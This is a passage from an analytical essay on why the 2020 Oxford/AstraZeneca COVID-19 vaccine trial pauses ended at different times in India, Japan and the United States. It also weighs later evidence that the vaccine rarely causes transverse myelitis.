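The pause still left local researchers with extra work. It had delayed the enrolment of 206 people. Some volunteers had missed the usual window of 21 to 35 days for a second injection, and the sites had to file reports explaining why. People who had passed screening before the pause needed a new COVID-19 test. Everyone enrolling or returning for a second dose signed a consent form that explained why the trial had stopped.

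Volunteers could weigh the risk of the trial against the risk they already faced. Francois Venter, a participant who also worked at a research institute of the same university, told the Daily Maverick that he ran a bigger risk by walking out of his front door in Johannesburg than by testing the vaccine. The comparison is fair in a pandemic, though a researcher is better placed than most volunteers to make it.

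### India: two boards and a list of conditions

On the same Tuesday, the Serum Institute sent Somani the recommendations of the British and Indian safety monitoring boards and asked to resume its trial. He agreed that day and revoked his order of 11 September, The Wire Science reported. The British board had recommended restarting all immunisations in the trials it monitored, and the Indian board had recommended that the Serum Institute enrol the remaining participants. Both boards attached conditions.

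The company submitted new consent documents, a plan for additional safety monitoring and a summary of how Indian volunteers had fared in the seven days after their first injection. None had suffered a serious adverse event, and the milder reactions had gone away without treatment. Somani required the company to screen volunteers with extra care, add information to the consent form and monitor closely for adverse events. He also asked for details of any medication used to manage them. Adar Poonawalla welcomed the approval on Twitter as a lesson in respecting the process, according to The Quint's *Serum Institute Gets Nod to Resume Oxford COVID-19 Vaccine Trial*.

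Of the five countries, India had the most visible second opinion, from a board that did not answer to Oxford. But the extra evidence was a seven-day summary covering first injections, which could not have picked up an illness with the British patient's timing, even in a much larger trial. She fell ill about three months after her first injection and shortly after her second. Somani therefore had to rely on people in Britain to judge whether the vaccine had harmed her. His order, as The Wire Science quoted it, cites the two boards and does not mention the MHRA's decision.

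The Serum Institute had promised on 10 September to pause until AstraZeneca restarted, so by that promise it could have resumed on the 12th. Somani's conditions delayed the restart by three days and gave volunteers a fuller consent form and closer monitoring. They were useful whatever had caused the illness, because they would help doctors notice a similar case sooner.

### Japan: a longer wait without published reasons

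AstraZeneca restarted its small Japanese trial on 2 October, according to Pharma Japan's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Resumes in Japan* (2020). In its announcement, *COVID-19 vaccine AZD1222 clinical trial resumed in Japan*, the company said only that the restart followed discussion with the Japanese agency. It did not describe what the agency asked for or read, or why Japan restarted almost three weeks after Britain.

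The wait might mean that Japanese officials examined the case more thoroughly, but it might equally mean that AstraZeneca sent them the material late or that a trial of 256 people was a low priority. Without the agency's reasons, it is impossible to tell how much its decision relied on those of other regulators.

AstraZeneca sponsored the two trials that were paused longest, in Japan and the United States. This may be partly because Oxford's trials were already waiting for advice from Oxford's board, while AstraZeneca had to make its case to regulators of trials which that board did not oversee. India's trial weakens this explanation somewhat, since it was also outside the board's remit and Somani cleared it in five days.

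### Five restarts, one investigation

In its Japanese announcement, AstraZeneca listed Britain, Brazil, South Africa, India and Japan as countries whose regulators had supported the independent committee's recommendations and "deemed that the trials are safe to resume". In his statement to the inquiry, Pollard similarly described the independent assessors and the regulators of three countries as agreeing after both pauses. They agreed that the trials should continue. Whether five approvals were stronger evidence than one that the vaccine had not caused the illness depends on how independently the regulators reached them.

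Suppose a competent reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous vaccine. If five reviewers investigate separately, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five get it wrong is one in 100,000. If four of them adopt the first one's conclusion, the chance is still 10%. The national authorities were somewhere between these two cases. They made their own decisions about consent and monitoring, but on the cause of the illness they were much closer to the second case, because the medical facts came from one patient whom doctors had examined in one country. If those doctors had misread a scan or left out a test, every later reviewer would have started from the same mistake.

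Adopting an earlier reviewer's judgement can be sensible if that reviewer was the best placed to make it, as Oxford's board probably was, because it had unmasked data from three countries. Another committee with the same file and less background might have added only a week's delay. Pollard argues that quick reviews probably saved many lives by making the vaccine available earlier, and he puts worldwide deaths in 2020 at about 10,000 a day. He ran the trials, so he had a stake in that view. He acknowledges that the date of the results depended on how fast COVID-19 cases accumulated among volunteers, so a day's pause need not have meant a day's delay to the vaccine. But with the epidemic at that scale, even a small chance of delaying the vaccine was a serious concern.

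Pollard would like regulators to share more work in a pandemic. Several inspected Oxford's trials to check that the records were reliable, and he suggests that one regulator could do this for the others under agreements made in advance. That seems right for inspections, since a fourth team of inspectors is unlikely to find what three others missed. Relying on a single review is less attractive for an unexplained illness. A second team of neurologists might well have read the original scans and test results differently, and could have worked during the same week as the first. None of the published accounts of the five restarts describes a foreign regulator commissioning a second review of this kind.

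By 14 October the sponsors had given the MHRA and the FDA identical packages of data on adverse reactions, but the MHRA had not discussed the September case with the FDA, according to the minutes of the Commission on Human Medicines. The American trial was then the only one still on hold.

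## The United States keeps its trial on hold, 6 September to 23 October 2020

The FDA let injections resume 41 days after the MHRA did, and FDA spokespeople repeatedly declined to comment. Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from the law on clinical holds, a few public statements and what unnamed people told reporters.

### The law on clinical holds

A sponsor must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA before testing an unapproved vaccine on people in the United States. The application describes the product, the safety data so far and the trial plan. The FDA can order a clinical hold before or during the trial under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010).

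When the FDA places a running trial on hold, the sponsor may not recruit anyone new. It should also stop giving the product to people already in the trial, unless the FDA specifically permits this for their safety. For a phase 2 or phase 3 trial, the FDA may order a hold if it finds that:

- volunteers face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
- the doctors running the trial are not qualified to do so;
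- the investigator brochure, which summarises what is known about the product for those doctors, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the application lacks information that the FDA requires to assess the risks to volunteers; or
- the plan for the trial is clearly too flawed to meet its own objectives.

One further ground concerns trials that exclude people who could have children, which did not matter here.

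The FDA can stop a trial solely because it has too little information to assess the risk, without concluding that the product is dangerous. British reviewers had "insufficient evidence" about the cause of the woman's illness and let the trial continue. The two situations differ somewhat, because the British reviewers lacked evidence that perhaps nobody had, while the American rule concerns information that the sponsor is responsible for supplying.

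Before ordering a hold, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can then give the order by telephone, and it has up to 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. To end the hold, the sponsor sends a written request and a "complete response" to the issues the FDA has raised. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to lift the hold or explain why it is keeping it. The director of the FDA division reviewing the application, or someone the director appoints, usually makes the decision. A sponsor that disagrees can ask the agency to reconsider.

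The 30-day deadline gives sponsors less protection than it seems to. If the FDA misses it, the trial stays on hold until the agency tells the sponsor otherwise. The FDA also decides whether a sponsor's response is complete, and the 30 days do not start until it is (*SOPP 8201*, 2023, a later version of the FDA vaccine centre's procedure for holds). A hold can therefore last as long as the sponsor takes to assemble the data, which depends partly on how much the FDA asks for.

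### Voluntary pause or clinical hold?

AstraZeneca announced the restart in *FDA authorises restart of the COVID-19 AZD1222 vaccine US Phase III trial*, where it again called the stop a "voluntary pause". But the title describes the FDA as authorising the restart, and a sponsor does not need the FDA's authorisation to end a purely voluntary pause. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anything the agency tells a sponsor about its trial is "solely advisory" unless the agency issues a hold order. If the FDA never issued one, its rules did not prevent AstraZeneca from resuming American injections on the same day Oxford resumed British ones, however reckless that would have been.

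Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, made the clearest public statement that there was an order. He told senators on 9 September that the trial was "as of yesterday, on clinical hold", according to Rev's *Senate Hearing on COVID-19 Vaccine Development Transcript September 9* (2020), and he used the term again when the committee's chairman asked about it. One of his institutes was helping to pay for the trial, so he was well placed to know. But he did not work for the FDA, and he used the term loosely, speaking also of a clinical hold "in multiple countries" when the FDA can order one only in the United States. The date he gave, 8 September, could be the day the FDA issued its order after learning of the pause, or the day the news broke.

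Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, confirmed in an Instagram interview with a Republican senator on 15 September that the trial was on hold. Maddipatla and Humer (2020), who reported the interview in *U.S. FDA's Hahn plans 'significant' work with AstraZeneca in COVID-19 trial inquiry*, quote nothing from him that shows whether the FDA had ordered the hold or the company had paused the trial itself. A later paper on the network that ran the American vaccine trials, *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*, describes the AstraZeneca trial as "placed on hold" and Johnson & Johnson's as having "brief study pauses". The difference in wording might be deliberate, though the same passage introduces both as pauses.

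This suggests that the FDA probably did impose a formal hold on the trial, on or soon after 8 September, when AstraZeneca had already paused it. The evidence is indirect because no hold letter appears to be public. The FDA now lets its vaccine staff order a hold without first trying to resolve the problem if a sponsor has already stopped a trial for safety reasons, but it added that policy only in September 2023, so the policy does not settle what happened in 2020.

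### What the FDA asked for

At first the American trial seemed likely to restart soon after the British one. Reuters' *AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine trial in US on hold until at least midweek*, published on 14 September, reported that trial staff were rescheduling enrolment and other procedures until at least the middle of that week. It also gave the first indication that the trial would wait for both the FDA and a safety panel to investigate. But the next day Hahn said that the agency did not "have all facts", did not know what had caused the illness and would do "very significant work" with the company.

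The reason for the wait became clearer at the start of October. Reuters' *FDA widens US safety inquiry into AstraZeneca coronavirus vaccine* cited three unnamed sources who said the FDA had asked for data from earlier trials of other Oxford-designed vaccines, including ones against flu and Middle East respiratory syndrome. All of them used a modified adenovirus, and the agency wanted to know whether similar side effects had occurred. The sources said the request did not mean the FDA thought there had been a problem. Two of the sources said the data were due that week but were in a different format from the one the FDA requires.

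The FDA also asked for detailed information on every neurological event in anyone who had received the COVID-19 vaccine, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, which cited people familiar with the request.

An Oxford spokesman confirmed part of this on the record, telling Fortune that the university was giving AstraZeneca all the data the FDA had requested, including data on the underlying technology and its safety in earlier trials. Oxford had the data, but AstraZeneca was the sponsor in the United States and dealt with the FDA, so the agency's questions and Oxford's answers presumably passed through the company.

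The safety monitoring boards had a more direct connection. Neergaard reported that Moncef Slaoui, the adviser to the American vaccine programme, said the British board had alerted its American counterparts when it paused vaccinations. The alert could have warned the American board quickly, but it did not give the FDA the records the agency wanted to examine.

The older trials were worth checking because, if the adenovirus itself could trigger inflammation of the spinal cord, an earlier vaccine built on it might have done so too. The records might also have settled the rumour that reached Jonathan Van-Tam in July, about a similar illness after an Ebola vaccine built on Oxford's virus. Published results gave some reassurance. Reuters looked at six papers on vaccines that used the virus and found one serious adverse event of note, which the researchers had judged unrelated. The FDA generally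 uses this kind of review to search the raw data for other side effects, Reuters' sources said, since a paper may leave out symptoms that its authors thought unimportant.

Still, finding nothing would not have proved much. If 1,000 people had received the earlier vaccines and the true risk of the illness was one in 5,000, there would be about an 82% chance that none of them had developed it. But a single case in the old records would have made the vaccine look much more suspicious, so the request makes sense as a search for bad news. Whether it justified weeks of delay depends on how likely the FDA thought it was to find any, which the agency has not disclosed.

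AstraZeneca's mid-September revision of the American trial plan also postponed the first check on whether the vaccine worked. Under the July version, the safety monitoring board was to make this check after about 40 volunteers had caught COVID-19, and the revision raised the number to 75. AstraZeneca would not explain the change. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland who was not involved in the trial, told Reuters that safety was probably a major reason, since a later check gives the board more data before it can recommend stopping early for success.

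### The same conclusion, 41 days later

The FDA seems to have finished its review by the middle of October. British regulators gave Reuters a draft letter to British volunteers, dated 14 October and signed by Oxford's vaccine team, and Metro Philadelphia carried the Reuters story. According to the letter, the FDA had "completed their analysis" and reached the same conclusion as the MHRA and the other regulators. AstraZeneca told Reuters that it could not verify the contents. The draft was also Oxford's account of a decision that the FDA had not announced.

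The MHRA had still not discussed the September case with the FDA by that date, so the two regulators seem to have reached the same conclusion separately. This makes the FDA's agreement somewhat stronger evidence than if it had simply followed Britain's decision, although both agencies relied on the same British doctors for the medical facts.

Pharma Manufacturing's *AstraZeneca may resume U.S. COVID-19 vaccine trial this week* (2020) dates the Reuters story to 20 October. Four unnamed sources had told Reuters that the trial could restart that week, and one said the FDA was requiring researchers to add information about the illness to the consent forms. AstraZeneca and Oxford announced the restart on Friday 23 October, each stating that the FDA had authorised it that day. Fox's CNN report, *AstraZeneca will resume its Covid-19 vaccine trial in the US* (2020), puts the authorisation on Thursday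 22 October, which would make the halt 46 days long. CNN also dates AstraZeneca's press release to that Thursday, so it may have got the day wrong.

AstraZeneca put the FDA's conclusion in its most favourable form, saying that the agency had reviewed all the safety data from trials worldwide and found it safe to resume. Zimmer, Wu and colleagues (2020) reported a more guarded version in The New York Times. Two vaccine experts who were not authorised to speak publicly told them that the FDA had not directly tied the vaccine to either the July or the September illness, but could not rule out a link. This is very close to the British finding of "insufficient evidence".

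The experts also said that the FDA had advised AstraZeneca to alert volunteers to symptoms such as weakness and numbness, which might be signs of a milder case. An independent safety board had completed its own review by then, according to *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine clinical trial resumes at UW* (2020), an announcement from the UW School of Medicine and Public Health, one of the trial sites. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* says that the researchers added more safety measures to the protocol.

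Britain and India had attached similar conditions in September. The longer American review included a search of older trials and may have produced reassuring findings that the FDA did not make public. But as far as the public could tell, the FDA knew no better than the MHRA had in September whether the vaccine had made the woman ill.

### Johnson & Johnson's 11-day pause

Johnson & Johnson announced the restart of its own trial on the same Friday. Its vaccine also used an adenovirus, though a human one, and its phase 3 trial, planned for 60,000 people, had begun in September. It announced on 12 October that it had paused the trial because a volunteer had an unexplained illness. Like AstraZeneca, it withheld the details, citing the patient's privacy. Bloomberg Businessweek later reported that a 25-year-old man had developed a blood clot in the brain, which led to bleeding.

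Eleven days after announcing the pause, Johnson & Johnson said that the illness had "no clear cause" and that it had found no evidence that the vaccine was responsible. Paul Stoffels, its chief scientific officer, told Zimmer and colleagues that nobody at the company knew whether the man had received the vaccine or a placebo. The American safety monitoring board, which also oversaw AstraZeneca's trial, could find out.

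The FDA declined to comment on either restart, so it is hard to know whether the agency had also placed Johnson & Johnson's trial on hold. If it had not, the company was legally free to restart once it and the board were satisfied, which could explain part of the difference in speed.

Johnson & Johnson's case would also have been easier to review quickly. The illness occurred in the company's own trial, so the company did not have to obtain records from another sponsor. AstraZeneca's patient was in an Oxford-sponsored trial in another country, under another board. Hers was the second neurological illness in that trial within about two months, so reviewers had to consider whether the two were connected, even after doctors had diagnosed the first as multiple sclerosis.

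The faster review was not necessarily better, because a quick finding of "no clear cause" can miss a real side effect that investigators identify only later. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* attributes the pauses in Johnson & Johnson's trial partly to blood clots linked to vaccine-induced thrombotic thrombocytopenia, a rare and dangerous clotting disorder that adenovirus vaccines can cause.

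### Why the American halt lasted 47 days

The few known dates allow a rough breakdown of the delay. If the FDA received the data by about 2 October, as Reuters' sources expected, more than half of the delay, 26 days, passed before it had everything it wanted to review. It then finished its analysis in about 12 days, and the trial restarted nine days later, perhaps while the sponsor and trial sites prepared the new consent forms. On this estimate, the FDA lifted the hold about three weeks after receiving the data, within the legal limit of 30 days.

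This fits the explanation reporters heard most often, that AstraZeneca was slow to send the data. People with knowledge of the FDA's talks with the company told The New York Times that slow delivery was partly to blame for the delay, and three former senior American officials told Bloomberg Businessweek that they had grown frustrated with the wait. All of these sources were unnamed, and the two groups may overlap. Officials also have an interest in blaming a company for a delay that their own agency imposed. AstraZeneca maintained that it shared all its data with regulators in a timely manner.

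None of these accounts gives the date on which the FDA asked for the older trials' data. AstraZeneca and Oxford took more than three weeks to collect them if the FDA asked on 9 September, but only about a week if it asked near the end of the month, which would be quick for raw data from trials of vaccines for several diseases. Without that date, it is impossible to tell how much of the delay was due to the company's slowness and how much to the agency's demands.

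Some evidence suggests that the companies did have trouble supplying the data. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that other vaccine makers answered the FDA's requests quickly, and that several American officials began to assume AstraZeneca and Oxford were having problems communicating. In public, AstraZeneca executives tended to describe the British trial as Oxford's, while Oxford's scientists, when asked about the American delay, tended to describe the American trial as AstraZeneca's. Both were right about who sponsored each trial, but the FDA needed one organisation to answer for all the data.

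The FDA also appears to have applied a stricter standard, at least for how much evidence it wanted. None of the public accounts of the five earlier restarts mentions a request for raw data from older vaccines. American officials had already been demanding before the pause. AstraZeneca had hoped to start its American trial in July, but officials first wanted to know that it could scale up manufacturing, and the FDA and others asked for detailed data on immune responses in people over 65. The trial began only at the end of August. The officials' demands for data therefore cannot be just a reaction to AstraZeneca's failure to mention the pause on the 8 September call.

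William Hartman, who led the trial at the University of Wisconsin, defended this caution, crediting American rules that were among "the most stringent" in the world. Hildegund Ertl, a vaccine researcher at the Wistar Institute, thought the FDA was being overly cautious, but told Fortune that it "has to be more careful" than European regulators because Americans are more suspicious of vaccines and more willing to sue. Neither took part in the FDA's review, so they were making informed guesses about its motives.

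The United States could also wait more easily than a country relying mainly on this vaccine, because Pfizer and Moderna already had large American trials under way. But the FDA's standard for restarting the trial does not look much stricter than Britain's. The FDA wanted to read more before deciding, but in the end it accepted a similar degree of doubt about the cause, with similar safeguards.

Damaged trust and ordinary thoroughness are harder to separate as possible reasons for the hold. Ahmed (2021), in *How AstraZeneca's errors eroded US confidence in its COVID shot*, wrote of "a series of blunders" that had weakened American authorities' confidence, and the 8 September call was an early one. A reviewer who suspects that a company leaves things out has good reason to insist on raw data instead of summaries. A former senior figure in the Trump administration told Bloomberg Businessweek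 that AstraZeneca had come to look like "the gang that couldn't shoot straight", and that officials would not go out of their way to help it succeed.

But this unnamed person was describing attitudes in the administration, which the FDA's reviewers may not have shared. Another unnamed former official told the magazine that the FDA did not want to slow things down. None of the sources claimed that the agency asked for any particular data because it distrusted the company. Distrust may have lengthened the list of questions, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

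There is even less evidence for the theory that the FDA feared looking political, though it had reason to. President Trump had promised that a vaccine could be ready before the election on 3 November, and a Kaiser Family Foundation poll cited by POZ found that 62% of Americans worried that political pressure would lead to a hasty authorisation. The FDA denied any political interference. Officials also saw that the pause could help their case, and Collins told the senators that it was "exhibit A" for the promise to put safety first, a claim that would have been harder to make if the trial had reopened within days.

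However, nobody quoted in these accounts, even anonymously, said that the election had delayed the restart. The timing also fits the theory poorly. The FDA cleared the trial 11 days before the vote, when an agency worried about appearances could have waited a little longer. Johnson & Johnson announced its own restart the same day, after a much shorter pause. The political climate might still have made reviewers more careful without anyone deciding to delay, and reporters would not have found evidence of that.

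The comparison with Johnson & Johnson weakens explanations that apply equally to both companies, such as the election or the general strictness of American rules. It fits better with causes particular to AstraZeneca: a second neurological illness, data spread across two organisations and several older trials, and perhaps a poor relationship with the regulator. Most likely, the FDA asked for considerably more than the other regulators had, and AstraZeneca and Oxford took weeks to provide it. Oxford confirmed on the record that the FDA wanted data from the older trials, but the claim that the company was slow to deliver the data rests almost entirely on anonymous sources.

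## What later evidence showed about the illness and the delay, 2020 to 2026

When injections resumed in the United States, no regulator could say what had inflamed the British woman's spinal cord, and the cause is still unknown. But researchers have since learned much more about whether the vaccine can cause such an illness, mostly from the medical records of people vaccinated after the trials.

### Three cases of myelitis

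Voysey and colleagues published the first combined results of the four Oxford trials in *The Lancet* in December 2020. They described three cases of transverse myelitis among 23,848 volunteers.

One volunteer, almost certainly the woman whose illness stopped the trials in September, fell ill 14 days after a second dose of the vaccine. A committee of independent neurologists thought she most likely had an "idiopathic, short segment, spinal cord demyelination", which means a loss of the insulating layer around nerve fibres for which doctors found no cause. Her case stayed listed as possibly related to vaccination.

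Another volunteer fell ill 10 days after a first dose of the vaccine, which fits the July case. Further tests revealed multiple sclerosis that had begun before the trial, and the site investigator changed the assessment of a link to the vaccine from possible to unlikely. The paper therefore supports AstraZeneca's explanation of the July illness, which outsiders could not verify in September. However, the trials' own investigators wrote the paper, and AstraZeneca reviewed it before submission.

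The last of the three had received the meningitis vaccine, not the new one, 68 days earlier. The site investigator at first thought that injection might be responsible, but a panel of neurologists later judged this unlikely. By then, all the volunteers in the trials had recovered or were stable or improving.

People who had received the new vaccine had slightly fewer serious adverse events than the control groups, 84 compared with 91. The comparison for myelitis, though, is based on only one unexplained case in each group.

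### How much one case can show

A rough calculation (the author's own illustration, not a regulator's) gives an idea of how far a single case should have changed anyone's mind.

By 4 November 2020 the four trials had followed their volunteers for a combined 74,341 months, or about 6,200 years. Slightly more than half the volunteers had received the vaccine, so the vaccine group accounted for about 3,100 of those years. Neurologists told KFF Health News that the background rate was about four cases per million people a year. At that rate, about 0.012 cases would be expected in the vaccine group by coincidence.

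If the vaccine causes myelitis in one of every 10,000 people, we would expect about 1.2 cases among the 12,021 recipients. The chance of seeing exactly one case is λe^(−λ), the standard formula for rare, independent events, where λ is the expected number of cases. That chance is about 36% if the vaccine is this dangerous and 1.2% if it is harmless, so the single case is about 29 times as likely if the vaccine is this dangerous.

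To turn this ratio into the probability that the vaccine is dangerous, a reviewer has to multiply it by the odds they would have given before anyone fell ill. They also have to choose what rate of harm to consider, because one case is weaker evidence for a rarer harm. The table gives the resulting probability that the vaccine causes myelitis at the stated rate.

| Probability before the illness | If the harm is 1 in 10,000 | If 1 in 100,000 | If 1 in 1,000,000 |
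|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 23% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 76% | 51% | 18% |

Two reviewers who agree on every medical fact could therefore end up at 3% and 76%. A reviewer who knows of many safe vaccines built on the same virus might start near the top of the table, while someone who believed the rumour about the Ebola vaccine might start near the bottom. The records of Oxford's older trials could have given the FDA a better starting point.

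The figure of 29 to 1 probably overstates the evidence, though, because myelitis was only one of dozens of illnesses that would have stopped the trials. A reviewer who thought there was a 10% chance that the vaccine caused one of these illnesses had to divide that 10% among them. If 30 illnesses were equally plausible, the chance that the vaccine caused myelitis would start at about 0.3%, and one case would raise it to about 9%, rather than the 76% reached by starting at 10%.

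The result also depends heavily on what counts as the same illness. Published background rates for transverse myelitis run from about one to eight cases per million a year, and at the top of that range the ratio falls to about 15 to 1. It falls much further if the right comparison is the wider group of sudden demyelinating illnesses. Patone, Handunnetthi and colleagues (2021), in *Neurological complications after first dose of COVID-19 vaccines and SARS-CoV-2 infection*, counted 1,105 people admitted to English hospitals with such illnesses, out of 32.6 million, over six months. At that rate the vaccine group would have had about 0.2 cases by coincidence, and one case favours the hypothesis that the vaccine is dangerous by only 2 to 1. But on such a broad definition the July volunteer arguably counts too, since the multiple sclerosis first came to light in the trial. With two cases the ratio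 rises back to about 13 to 1. Probably no one could have settled this in September 2020, when doctors were still arguing over whether to call the diagnosis "confirmed".

If the meningitis vaccine did not cause the myelitis case in the control group, that case was a coincidence with about a 1% chance of happening at the usual background rate. It may just have been an unlikely event. Doctors may also find more myelitis in people they watch closely than in the general population, in which case the estimate of expected coincidental cases was too low.

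*Acute Transverse Myelitis (ATM)* (Román, Gracia and colleagues, 2021) called the same three cases, among 11,636 participants, "extremely high" compared with a rate of 0.5 cases per million coronavirus infections. But the three cases include the volunteer who never had the vaccine and the one with multiple sclerosis. The 11,636 are the people in the main analysis of whether the vaccine worked, fewer than half of those whom the researchers followed for safety. The 0.5 per million comes from dividing 43 published case reports by 86 million infections, although most doctors who treat a patient with myelitis never publish a report. One unexplained case among 12,021 vaccinated people is much less alarming, though still more than one would expect.

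### What the records of millions of people show

The trials were too small to settle the question, so researchers turned to hospital and insurance records once mass vaccination began. They used two main methods. In observed-versus-expected studies, they compared the number of cases in the weeks after vaccination with the number predicted from earlier years' records. In self-controlled case series, they looked only at people who fell ill and checked whether the illness tended to come soon after an injection or at some other time. Each patient served as their own comparison, so lasting differences between people, such as sex or a chronic disease, could not distort the result.

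The early studies found little evidence of a link. Patone and colleagues used a self-controlled design on records covering 20.4 million first doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine in England, and found that sudden demyelinating illnesses were no more common than usual in the 28 days after vaccination, with a ratio of 0.97. But they did not report transverse myelitis separately. If it made up a tenth of hospital admissions for these illnesses, doubling its rate would have raised the total by only 10%, well within the study's margin of error.

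In *Association between covid-19 vaccination, SARS-CoV-2 infection…*, Li, Raventós and colleagues (2022) did examine myelitis separately, using British and Catalan records of 8.3 million vaccinated people. They found fewer than five cases in each vaccinated group and could not analyse them. They concluded that there was no safety signal for myelitis, but they had too few cases to detect one.

*Safety of COVID-19 vaccination and acute neurological events*, by Walker, Schultze and colleagues, had more data, with 199 cases among 7.8 million recipients of the AstraZeneca vaccine in England. The rate in the 4 to 28 days after a first dose was 1.51 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.37). The researchers reasonably described this as no clear evidence of an association. But the interval also includes a doubling of the risk, so the result is not evidence that the vaccine was harmless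 in this respect.

Most later studies point the other way. The largest, *COVID-19 vaccines and adverse events of special interest* (Faksova, Walsh and colleagues, 2024), compared observed with expected cases among 99 million vaccinated people in eight countries. In the 42 days after a first AstraZeneca dose, transverse myelitis was 1.91 times as common as earlier records predicted. The increase was statistically significant but fell short of the threshold the researchers had set for a priority signal, which required the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 1.5.

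A weakness of this method is that 2021 differed from earlier years in many ways besides vaccination, including the spread of a virus that can itself cause myelitis. An Australian team therefore checked the result with a self-controlled design, using linked records of 6.7 million people in the state of Victoria. *Acute disseminated encephalomyelitis and transverse myelitis following COVID-19 vaccination* (2024) gives a ratio of 2.49 after a first AstraZeneca dose and no association for the mRNA vaccines made by Pfizer and Moderna. The team had not used these records in the eight-country study, but that study also covered Victoria, so some patients may appear in both.

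The newest of these studies, *The association between acute transverse myelitis and COVID‐19 vaccination in Korea* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), found 159 eligible patients in South Korea's national insurance claims. The rate of transverse myelitis in the 42 days after an AstraZeneca injection was 3.31 times the rate in the comparison period, the highest estimate of all.

| Study | Place | Illness | Days after injection | Ratio for the AstraZeneca vaccine (95% interval) |
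|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patone and colleagues | England | All sudden demyelinating illnesses | 1–28 | 0.97 (0.78–1.22) |
| Walker and colleagues | England | Transverse myelitis | 4–28 | 1.51 (0.96–2.37) |
| Faksova and colleagues | Eight countries | Transverse myelitis | 0–42, first dose | 1.91 (1.22–2.84) |
| *Acute disseminated encephalomyelitis and transverse myelitis* | Victoria, Australia | Transverse myelitis | 42-day window, first dose | 2.49 (1.07–5.79) |
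| Lim and colleagues | South Korea | Transverse myelitis | 1–42 | 3.31 (1.81–6.05) |

The Korean figure is open to some doubt. Lim and colleagues also found raised rates after the Pfizer (1.99) and Moderna (2.57) vaccines, but the Australian study did not. All the vaccines might provoke the illness through the immune reaction they share. But recently vaccinated people who had heard about myelitis in the news may also have been quicker to see a doctor about numb legs, which would raise the ratio for every vaccine. South Korea has nearly twice as many MRI scanners per person as the average wealthy country, so those who went were likely to get a scan. The researchers acknowledge that some patients may have had the first attack of another disease, such as multiple sclerosis. The AstraZeneca estimate is based on 45 people, 27 of whom fell ill in the 42-day window.

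Still, all four estimates for myelitis itself are above 1, three of them clearly, and they draw on records from different health systems. Faksova and colleagues and the Australian team also found an excess of acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, a related inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. The vaccine probably does cause transverse myelitis, though rarely. The evidence is weaker than for several of its other side effects, and a single well-designed study with firm diagnoses could change this conclusion.

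If the risk is real, it is tiny. The Australian estimate is 1.82 extra cases per million doses, or about one in 550,000. This rules out a risk near the one in 10,000 used in the calculation above. A vaccine that harmful would have caused about 2,000 cases among the 20.4 million people in the English records. In the four weeks after a first AstraZeneca dose, Patone and colleagues found 144 admissions for demyelinating illnesses and 185 for encephalitis, meningitis and myelitis combined, most of which would have happened without the vaccine.

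Waiting longer in 2020 could not have produced this answer. At one case in 550,000 doses, researchers would have to give about 1.6 million people one dose each to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case caused by the vaccine. The American trial planned for 30,000 volunteers. The regulators who restarted early were right that the risk was acceptable, but neither they nor the FDA six weeks later could have known it was this small.

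The later studies also do not settle whether the vaccine caused the British woman's illness, and "insufficient evidence" would still be a reasonable verdict on her case. If a vaccine doubles the rate of an illness for six weeks, about half the cases among vaccinated people in those weeks are due to the vaccine and half would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which are which. In addition, the eight-country and Australian studies found excess cases after first doses, but she fell ill after her second.

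### Warnings and compensation

European regulators recommended warnings about transverse myelitis before most of these studies appeared. The European Medicines Agency first recommended listing it as a possible side effect of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. In January 2022 the agency's safety committee recommended the same for AstraZeneca's, with the frequency given as unknown. The committee relied mainly on reports of individual cases and considered a causal link at least a reasonable possibility. It still considered the vaccine's benefits greater than its risks.

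South Korea went further in March 2023, when its vaccine safety research centre concluded that myelitis was significantly more common after the AstraZeneca and mRNA vaccines, and the authorities extended support for medical expenses to people who had developed it. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *Authorities Confirm Causality Between COVID-19 Vaccine and Acute Transverse Myelitis* overstates the finding, since the article reports only that there may be a causal relationship. A government can sensibly pay on the basis of a possible link, because paying a few patients whom the vaccine did not harm costs little, and refusing those whom it did harm would be unfair to people who took it partly to protect others. The researchers had begun their analysis because of the cases in the AstraZeneca trials, so the alarm of 2020 eventually led to a fuller investigation.

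The vaccine's best-established neurological side effect was not myelitis but Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Faksova and colleagues counted 190 cases after first AstraZeneca doses, against an expected 76. Estimates of the extra risk range from about 4 per million recipients (Patone and colleagues) to 11 per million (Walker and colleagues). Even the higher rate was too low for the trials to detect. Regulators spent the autumn of 2020 studying one participant's myelitis, which was a real but minor risk of the vaccine. They had no way to detect the larger risks then, including the blood clots that led several countries to suspend the vaccine in 2021.

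COVID-19 was more dangerous to the nervous system than the vaccine. Patone and colleagues estimated 145 extra cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome per 10 million people who tested positive, against 38 per 10 million who received the AstraZeneca vaccine. Admissions for encephalitis, meningitis and myelitis were 2.7 times as common as usual in the month after a positive test, and barely more common after the vaccine. A volunteer who missed an injection in September 2020 might not have caught the virus, so not every delay was necessarily harmful. But caution about the vaccine also led to some neurological illness, which reviewers who considered only the injection would have missed.

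### What the short halts cost

The halts in Britain, Brazil and South Africa probably cost the Oxford trials very little.

Many volunteers in Britain received their second injection much later than the usual four weeks. Voysey and colleagues attribute the delay to the late decision to add a second dose and the time it took to manufacture and release a new batch. The dates support their account and suggest that the pause played little part. The volunteers who received a half dose by mistake had their first injection between 31 May and 10 June, and half of them had their second within 84 days, which means by 2 September, before the pause began. For the rest, a six-day pause can explain only a small part of a gap of two or three months.

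A longer gap between doses did not obviously harm the results. Among people who received two full doses, the vaccine prevented 65% of symptomatic cases when the injections were at least six weeks apart and 53% when they were closer together, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

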